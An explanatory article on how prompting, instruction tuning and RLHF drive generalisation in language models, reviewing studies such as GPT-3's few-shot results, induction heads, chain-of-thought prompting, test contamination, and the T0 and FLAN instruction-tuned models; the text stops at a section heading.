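# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and prompting as drivers of generalisation in generative AI models

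## How generative models are given tasks, and what generalising means

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces content such as text, images or video. The most widely used kind is the large language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Until about 2019, a developer who wanted to summarise posts, translate letters and sort customer reviews usually trained a separate model for each task. Today one language model can do all three, along with many tasks that nobody had in mind when it was trained.

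Prompting and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are often credited for generative models' ability to generalise. In prompting, the user gives the task in the model's input. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. How much each method contributes is hard to settle, partly because researchers use "generalise" to mean several different things.

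### Giving a model its task

To build a model that summarised posts from the online forum Reddit, an engineer using the older method collected posts with matching summaries and trained a general language model further on those pairs. The resulting model did little besides summarise posts. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as common practice only a few years earlier, with one model for summaries, another for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and a third for labelling parts of speech.

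A user can give a generative model a task by writing a prompt, such as "Summarise this post in one sentence" followed by the post. Replacing the instruction with "Is the writer of this post angry?" changes the task without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful. The approach spread around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples.

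GPT-3 was a base model, meaning a model trained only to predict its data (for text, the next token), before any training to follow instructions. Such a model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. A user has a better chance of getting a summary from a base model by writing several posts, each followed by its summary, and then the new post, so that a summary is the most likely continuation.

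### Training after the base model

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries to train summarisers in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. If the examples cover many tasks, each phrased as a written instruction, the procedure is called instruction tuning.

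SFT requires someone to write a good answer. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier, and RLHF relies on that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT later shared. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for an SFT stage of some 13,000 prompts. For another dataset of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like an answer. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labelled anything in that stage, so the contractors'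 preferences could influence it only through the reward model, and RLHF can generalise well only if the reward model does.

The reward model learns from pairs. It gives a score r to the answer a person preferred and another to the answer the person rejected, and training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives two summaries of the same post scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first summary. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the scores are corrected by more. Scores of 12 and 11 would imply the same 73%, because only the difference enters the formula,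 so a reward score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

The reinforcement learning stage then maximises an average over prompts x and over the answers y that the model gives to them:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The reward term pulls the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the SFT model it started as. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. In practice, the penalty for each sampled answer is β times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the SFT model. An answer that has become ten times as likely is penalised by 2.3β, or about 0.12 points of reward at β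 = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and it learned from comparisons of answers that earlier versions of the language model wrote. As training changes the answers, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its own training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls this mismatch reward shift. If the language model changes too much, it can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

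Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains the model with reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a program that checks the answer instead of from human preferences. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to sum the primes below 20, and the checker extracts the final number and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. For a programming task, the checker runs tests on the code.

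That last point matters because much of the recent evidence about reinforcement learning and generalisation comes from RLVR. RLVR and RLHF both train on rollouts, which are complete answers or attempts sampled from the model during training, and both normally use on-policy data, meaning data sampled from the current version of the model. A finding that depends only on these shared features may carry over to RLHF, but one that depends on the reward being correct may not, because a reward model makes mistakes that a sound checker does not. Lambert also reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty once they moved to checkable rewards, so an RLVR experiment can differ from RLHF in that respect too.

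### Five things that "generalising" can mean

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers that test generalisation in language processing in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, and found little agreement on what good generalisation is. For decades the usual test was to split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Models became very good at this, and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Other researchers then found that models with top scores often relied on shortcuts that failed when the test data differed slightly from the training data.

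The review sorts tests into six types, among them generalisation across tasks, across languages and across domains (a domain being a body of text with its own topics or style). Training on human judgements raises two further questions that its list leaves out. One is whether the model suits people who gave no feedback. The other is whether a value or habit that people rewarded in one setting appears in settings the training never touched. For a model that learned to summarise English Reddit posts, the tests might look like this:

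| Kind of generalisation | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Some Reddit posts | Other Reddit posts |
| New tasks | Summarising posts | Answering questions about posts |
| New domains or languages | Reddit posts in English | News articles, or posts in Japanese |
| New judges | Feedback from one group of people | Ratings from people outside that group |
| New situations that call on the same values or habits | Feedback against summaries with invented facts | A medical question to which the model has no answer |

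Test inputs of the same kind as the training inputs are in-distribution, and those of a different kind are out-of-distribution. A model can do well in one row of the table and badly in the next, and even within a row the difference between training and test data varies a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues tested generalisation to new judges by training reward models on four groups of contractors and predicting the choices of a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The drop was small, but the fifth group did the same job under the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of readers with quite different tastes.

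Mathematical results on RLHF cover less than the table does. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved a bound on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times the data halves the bound. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of some features and that the data cover those features well enough. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* drops the assumption of a fixed, known reward and splits the error into three parts, which come from having finitely many prompts and rollouts, from reward shift, and from the way training estimates and clips the KL penalty. Such bounds limit how much performance on a sample of prompts can differ from performance on the population the sample was drawn from, but they do not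 explain why a model that learned from feedback on summaries would do well at another task.

Hupkes and colleagues point out that developers often keep the training data of large models private, which makes it hard to tell whether a test item is new to the model. "Out-of-distribution" in most studies of post-training therefore means outside the distribution of the *post-training* data. Kirk and colleagues, for example, trained summarisers on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. The articles differed from the fine-tuning data, but the base model had probably already been trained on news, since its training data included a large body of web text. This design can still fairly compare two fine-tuning methods, because both start from the same base model, but it cannot show that either method produced the ability to read news.

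### Absolute score and generalisation gap

Researchers report out-of-distribution results in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions. The absolute score is how well the model does on the unfamiliar test. The generalisation gap is in-distribution performance minus out-of-distribution performance, and a smaller gap counts as better.

Suppose model A's summaries score 60 on Reddit posts and 45 on news articles, while model B's score 50 and 42. Model A is better on both and would be the better choice for summarising news, even though B generalises better when measured by the gap between the two scores, which is 8 points for B and 15 for A. A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 3 when the material changes, which suggests that most of its advantage was specific to Reddit. A larger change of material might eliminate the lead.

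A model can also have a small gap because it does badly on both tests. If it writes only nonsense, it scores 0 on both and its gap is 0. The choice of test can also widen or narrow the gap. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of a human judge, and scored each summary by whether GPT-4 preferred it to a reference summary from the dataset. If the reference summaries are better for news than for Reddit, every model will score lower on news, even if its own summaries are equally good on both. The gap is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same pair of tests, alongside their absolute scores.

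### Elicitation and new ability

Post-training can raise a score by making a model reliably use an ability it already had, which is called elicitation, or by giving it an ability it lacked. Lambert argues that post-training is, to a first approximation, elicitation, and compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. A team improves the car over a season by working on everything around the chassis. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by revising the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining alone. A user would notice a much more capable model, but much of that capability may already have been in the base model. The scores after training are not enough to tell, so the base model has to be tested with a better prompt or over many attempts.

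Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied the difference in a deliberately simple setting. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and gave a reward only when the whole quotation appeared. Qwen2-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, already produced it about 3.5% of the time and became reliable after a slow start. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B produced it about 0.5% of the time and never learned, because it was so rarely rewarded. A graded reward, which also gives credit for getting closer, could teach behaviour that the starting model had almost no chance of producing. Reciting a quotation is a very limited ability, so the numbers should not be applied to mathematics or programming in general. But the outcome depended so heavily on the reward that it is hard to treat elicitation as a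 fixed property of reinforcement learning. The experiment also shows that whether a model "already had" an ability is a matter of degree. Lambert limits the elicitation view too, expecting it to hold for light post-training but not for the much heavier reinforcement learning behind the leading models.

### Taking the popular claim apart

Statements that RLHF generalises well are common and usually broad. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, credits RLHF models with impressive generalisation to new prompts and new human feedback. Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning. Put together with the case for prompting, the popular claim contains at least five statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

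1. A base model can do a task from the prompt alone, without separate training for that task.
2. Instruction tuning makes a model more reliable on tasks that the tuning left out.
3. RLHF improves results on unfamiliar inputs beyond what SFT achieves from the same base model.
4. The human preferences are what cause that improvement.
5. The training creates abilities, as opposed to eliciting them.

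The fourth statement is the easiest to assume without noticing. Unlike SFT, RLHF trains on the model's own rollouts, scores whole answers rather than individual tokens, pushes the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones, and uses human comparisons. RLVR shares all of these features except the last, so if it broadens a model in the same way as RLHF, human preferences are probably not the reason.

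A rival explanation is that this generality comes mostly from the base model. Cooper and colleagues attribute the flexibility of current systems to the scale of their training and to pretraining on large, varied data. They note that language models have existed since at least the 1980s, and that those of the early 2000s used 5 to 10 tokens of context, while modern ones use thousands. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew whether the generality people observed came from the training methods, the size of the models or the breadth of the data. These explanations are compatible, since scale might produce abilities that prompting and RLHF then make usable. They lead to different predictions, though. If the base model is the main source of generality, a large one should show much of the same breadth after a less resource-intensive method than RLHF, and RLHF should add little breadth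 to a small model with narrow pretraining.

Post-training is easier to study than pretraining. A research group can apply several kinds of post-training to one base model at modest cost, but changing the pretraining means building a new base model each time. Cooper and colleagues put the price of a single leading model at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars in 2023. Controlled experiments have therefore concentrated on post-training, with the base model held fixed. Even so, when *RLHF Deciphered* appeared, there was no comprehensive answer to how the effects of RLHF and SFT change with model size.

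## GPT-3 and tasks given in the prompt

Researchers can test, without any post-training, whether a base model can do a task from the prompt alone. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2 that year, observed that systems of the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to learn a task well, and that producing enough datasets to cover every task would be very difficult. To get a summary of a news article from GPT-2, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after the article. Web users often write this abbreviation, short for "too long; didn't read", before a short version of a long post.

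The test used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the cue raised GPT-2's average score from 15.0 to 21.4. The summaries were still poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0 and the best system trained for the task scored 32.8.

### GPT-3 with no examples, one example and many

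GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on each task with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit into 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100 (few-shot).

The table compares GPT-3 with the best earlier result on each test. Most of the earlier results came from systems fine-tuned on the task, typically with thousands of examples. All scores are out of 100.

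| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (student questioning a teacher about a text) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
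| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

Few-shot prompting won on the first two tests, came close on the next two and lost by 30 to 53 points on the last three. On WiC, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, few-shot GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while the best fine-tuned system scored 76.1%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt without success. They noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at comparing two pieces of text, and suggested this might be because it processes text only from left to right.

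Prompting needed far fewer task examples than fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system, however, reached 89.0.

Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models in the same way, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that larger models usually gained more from examples in the prompt. On WebQuestions, examples raised the smallest model's score from 1.8 to 5.5 and GPT-3's from 14.4 to 41.5. GPT-3 gained 27 points and the smallest model 4, but both scores roughly tripled, so the size of the difference depends on whether one compares points or ratios. The evidence from LAMBADA is clearer, since examples lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7 to 22.0 and raised GPT-3's from 76.2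 to 86.4.

Some of the tests were tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data. In one, it had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had. The improvement on the first task looks like learning from the prompt, though the examples may also have clarified an unclear instruction. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its prompt or recognised them from its training, and expected the answer to vary by task. It must have learned to translate during training, for instance, but a word that the researchers had just made up could hardly have been in its training data.

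### How a model could learn from its prompt

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed a mechanism. Models such as GPT-3 are transformers, a type of neural network whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token:

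1. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head gives most weight to earlier positions that came just after "cat". Here that is the position of "sat".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

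The same steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat". The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences that never appeared in training, so it allows a simple kind of out-of-distribution generalisation. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. If so, a model could label a film review in a few-shot prompt by copying the label of a similar earlier review.

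To test the idea, the researchers followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed during a short early period, when in-context learning also improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, so other mechanisms could matter more there. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a broader ability than doing a task from examples.

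Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered an account at a more abstract level. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts documents well has to infer what kind of document it is processing. Examples in a prompt supply evidence of the same sort about the task. In simplified form, the model's prediction is a weighted average over the tasks it knows:

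P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the task "say whether the review is positive" and 10% to "name the film's genre", and each example in the prompt is ten times as likely under the genre task. The probability of the genre task rises to 53% after one example and 92% after two. This is a theory of elicitation because the examples only indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, without teaching it anything about film genres.

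Both accounts could be true, since induction heads might be part of how a transformer makes the inference. But networks can also learn in context without induction heads. Xie and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, on a small artificial dataset and found that they learned in context too.

### Examples with the wrong labels

If examples mainly identify a task, their labels may not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They ran six language models, the largest being GPT-3, in two ways each. Prompts normally contained 16 examples. In one condition, the researchers drew the labels at random, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative".

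Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In follow-up tests, the models scored better with examples that had only wrong labels than with no examples.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to predict the label directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, and relied on pretraining to connect a text with its label. This fits Xie and colleagues' theory well.

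But random labels contain no rule for a model to follow instead of the usual one. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, supplied such a rule by reversing every label, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows its examples should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later model from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, and small models hardly changed their answers. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that reversed labels usually made a significant difference to the open models LLaMA and Falcon. The result of Min and colleagues therefore holds for the models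 they tested, but not for language models in general.

Wei and colleagues also measured the effect of post-training by comparing PaLM, a Google base model, with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. When all the labels in the prompt were reversed, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%. This is worse than guessing and shows that PaLM was following the reversed labels, so a model can follow an unusual rule from a prompt without instruction tuning or human feedback. Flan-PaLM never did worse than guessing. However, it did better than PaLM when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning new labels but less able to set aside the usual meaning of familiar ones.

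### Asking for the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. In its first form, the prompt contained several problems with worked solutions. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced these examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", placed after the question. They then used a second prompt to get the final answer from the model's reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K.

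| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The wording of the prompt made a large difference to accuracy. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. The method did not help with easy arithmetic or common-sense questions, and it had little effect in small models.

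Some of the gains also depended on how the model was asked for its final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one way of asking but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Many of the original errors were probably answers in the wrong format. The gain on MultiArith was almost the same either way, so answer format does not explain it.

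"Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic, so text-davinci-002 must already have been able to solve many of these problems when it wrote down intermediate steps. The effect did not depend on post-training, since the prompt also raised the accuracy of the base model PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. A study of post-training that gives the base model only the question may therefore attribute to training a gain that this prompt could have produced.

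### Memorised questions and altered tasks

A high score is weak evidence of generalisation if the test questions were in the training data. Most of GPT-3's training data came from the web, where many test questions also appear. OpenAI tried to remove the overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 again on a "clean" part of each test, leaving out any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. This removed more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, yet most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, 29% of the questions were flagged, and the score on the rest was 3 points lower than on the full test. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. The researchers left out several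 tests based on Wikipedia because nearly all of their text was in the training data. The check can miss paraphrased questions because it looks only for copied wording.

A task may be so common in a model's training data that the model can do only the usual version, even when the particular question is new to it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) examined this by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks while keeping the reasoning the same. In addition, for example, they changed the number base. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, where the highest digit is 8, 7 + 5 is one nine plus three, which gives a 3 and a carried 1, so the answer is 63. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped.

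The researchers also checked whether a model had understood the new rule, for example by asking which number follows another in base 9. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 with zero-shot prompts. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks and also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

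One objection is that the altered tasks may be harder. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, even though they understand how carrying works. Wu and colleagues chose the number bases with this in mind, but matching the difficulty of both versions is hard to do for all 11 tasks. The drop is therefore better evidence of uneven skill than of pure memorisation. GPT-4 and Claude had both been through RLHF, so human feedback had not removed the unevenness. All four models date from 2023 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the drop may not be the same size in current models.

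### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

GPT-3's few-shot scores were usually below those of fine-tuned systems, but those systems had far more data and were tested on questions of the same kind as their training examples, so the gap may not show that prompting is a weaker substitute for training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using information from the same datasets and tested what else the model could infer from it. In one condition they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, and in the other they put the documents in the prompt of an instruction-tuned version.

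One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was right almost every time when the dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on it, because it tended to give names that had appeared as answers during training. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

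The other tests gave less extreme results. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger dataset around 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented ones so that pretraining could not help. A document might imply that "gruds" are a kind of "abmes" and that abmes are "rony", and the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. Prompting did better than fine-tuning overall, both at such deductions and at reversals. Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts elsewhere in the documents supported them. When the training documents gave only a category's parent category and the model had to infer the rest, both methods did badly and prompting was hardly better.

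The weakness of fine-tuning was partly due to the data. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the documents, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then worked better than before, and in many cases better than prompting. The model could draw the conclusions when the facts were in its prompt, and after training on those conclusions it could use them without the prompt.

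The study covers one model, and its invented words may have affected the two methods differently. It also concerns SFT on new facts, so it does not show how prompting would compare with RLHF. But it is evidence against the assumption that changing the weights always produces broader learning than a prompt.

### Tasks that pretraining did not cover

Examples in a prompt can fail to specify a task. If the only example turns 2 into 4, the rule could be to double the number, square it or add 2, and the answer for 3 would be 6, 9 or 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even an ideal predictor makes errors when the prompt is short or noisy. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the prompt contained too little evidence, or that the model did not use the evidence it had. Adding examples fixes the first problem but not necessarily the second.

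Pretraining also limits what prompting can do. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments and reports that in-context learning tends to fail on types of task that were absent from pretraining, and that models pretrained on more varied tasks do better on unfamiliar ones. This supports the view that much of the breadth of prompting comes from the base model's data.

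*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the limit, using the same Bayesian picture as Xie and colleagues. An ideal Bayesian predictor multiplies the initial probability of each task by the evidence from the examples, so a task with an initial probability of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. If the instruction is unfamiliar but the task has a nonzero initial probability, the predictor can still identify the task from enough examples. In the simplest case, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as it does with a familiar instruction.

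Real models need not behave like this ideal predictor. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) considers a learner trained on a fixed collection of linear regression tasks, where it must infer the relation between numbers from examples. The training objective seems to favour treating every new prompt as one of the old tasks or a mixture of them, so success on an unseen task is puzzling. The study analyses the problem with kernel regression, a simple method that uses fixed features instead of learning its own. As the training data grew, this method learned increasingly complex parts of the in-context solution. At least in this small mathematical setting, in-context learning does not require the elaborate internal features of a large language model.

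A task outside pretraining may also be a combination of tasks inside it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* shows that an agent can complete such a task if it has a plan that divides the task into steps, each of which the model can identify and do from a prompt. Errors add up across the steps, so a task with ten steps that each fail 1% of the time could fail up to 10% of the time.

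## T0 and FLAN: training on many written instructions

GPT-3 usually did better with worked examples in its prompt than with an instruction alone. In 2021, two research groups tried to remove the need for these examples by instruction tuning models on datasets that already had correct answers. Nobody compared or rated the models' answers, so these experiments show what instruction tuning can do without human preferences.

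*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) described T0, a model from the open research project BigScience. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) described Google's FLAN.

### From a labelled dataset to instructions

One of the datasets behind both models contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, with a label for whether the two questions ask the same thing. A record might look like this:

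- question 1: How do I learn Spanish?
- question 2: What is the best way to learn Spanish?
- label: 1 (duplicates)

A template is a piece of text with gaps for the questions, plus a rule that turns the label into words. Three of T0's templates would turn the record into these training examples:

| Prompt | Answer to learn |
|---|---|
| Are the questions "How do I learn Spanish?" and "What is the best way to learn Spanish?" asking the same thing? | yes |
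| How do I learn Spanish? What is the best way to learn Spanish? Pick one: These questions are "duplicates" or "not duplicates". | duplicates |
| Can an answer to "How do I learn Spanish?" also be used to answer "What is the best way to learn Spanish?" | yes |

Another template is worded as a request from a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Some templates reverse a task, so that, for example, the model receives a film rating and has to write a matching review. The training is ordinary SFT on the answers in the right-hand column.

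Thirty-six volunteers wrote the prompt templates for T0, which was trained on about eight templates per dataset. The FLAN team wrote ten per dataset and included a list of the possible answers in each classification prompt.

### Holding out whole kinds of task

The T0 and FLAN teams each sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task and kept some of those kinds out of training entirely, so that they could test the models on unfamiliar kinds of task. Splitting each dataset at random would have tested the models only on new questions from familiar tasks.

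T0 started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and was trained on 39 datasets. Its training left out four kinds of task: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), coreference (working out who or what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained several versions of FLAN, each with a different kind of task held out for testing.

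The table gives T0's accuracy on six of its 11 held-out datasets. The scores for T5 and T0 are medians over several prompts, and the GPT-3 scores are zero-shot results with a single prompt.

| Held-out test | T5 before training | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference, two answers) | 51.8 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| CB (inference, three answers) | 33.9 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 55.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
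| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | 48.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 27.7 | 33.7 | 78.9 |

T5 scored close to chance on all six. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11 datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. GPT-3's published scores may overstate its ability. When Sanh and colleagues ran it on RTE with ten different prompts, it scored 58.8% with the best prompt and close to chance with the other nine. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers chose its template using separate development data.

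The gains were smallest on tasks that already resemble predicting the next words of a text. T0 scored below GPT-3 on HellaSwag and Winogrande, and FLAN outperformed its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Instructions add little to such tasks and can lower scores. Removing the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts raised T0's score from 33.7% to 57.9%.

### Replacing the examples

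Wei and colleagues also tested LaMDA-PT with worked examples in the prompt, which helps show whether instruction tuning gave FLAN new abilities. The translation score in the table is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Held-out test | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
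| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film review) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| ANLI R1 (difficult inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

In the first three rows, FLAN did about as well from an instruction as its base model did from up to ten examples. LaMDA-PT could already translate French and answer trivia questions, so this part of the gain came from eliciting existing skills. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Examples hardly helped LaMDA-PT on ANLI, while FLAN gained eight points. That gain could reflect a new skill or an existing one that the examples failed to elicit. LaMDA-PT was also tested with prompts written for GPT-3, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference.

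Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks would have the same effect without instructions. They trained a model on the same datasets with the instructions removed, so that a translation example contained only a sentence and its French version. Its average score on four held-out kinds of task was 37.3, against 55.2 for the model trained with instructions. Putting the name of the task and dataset before each input gave about 47. The model trained without instructions was at a disadvantage because the test prompts contained instructions and its training examples had none. That disadvantage matters in practice because users write instructions.

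### Number of tasks, wording and model size

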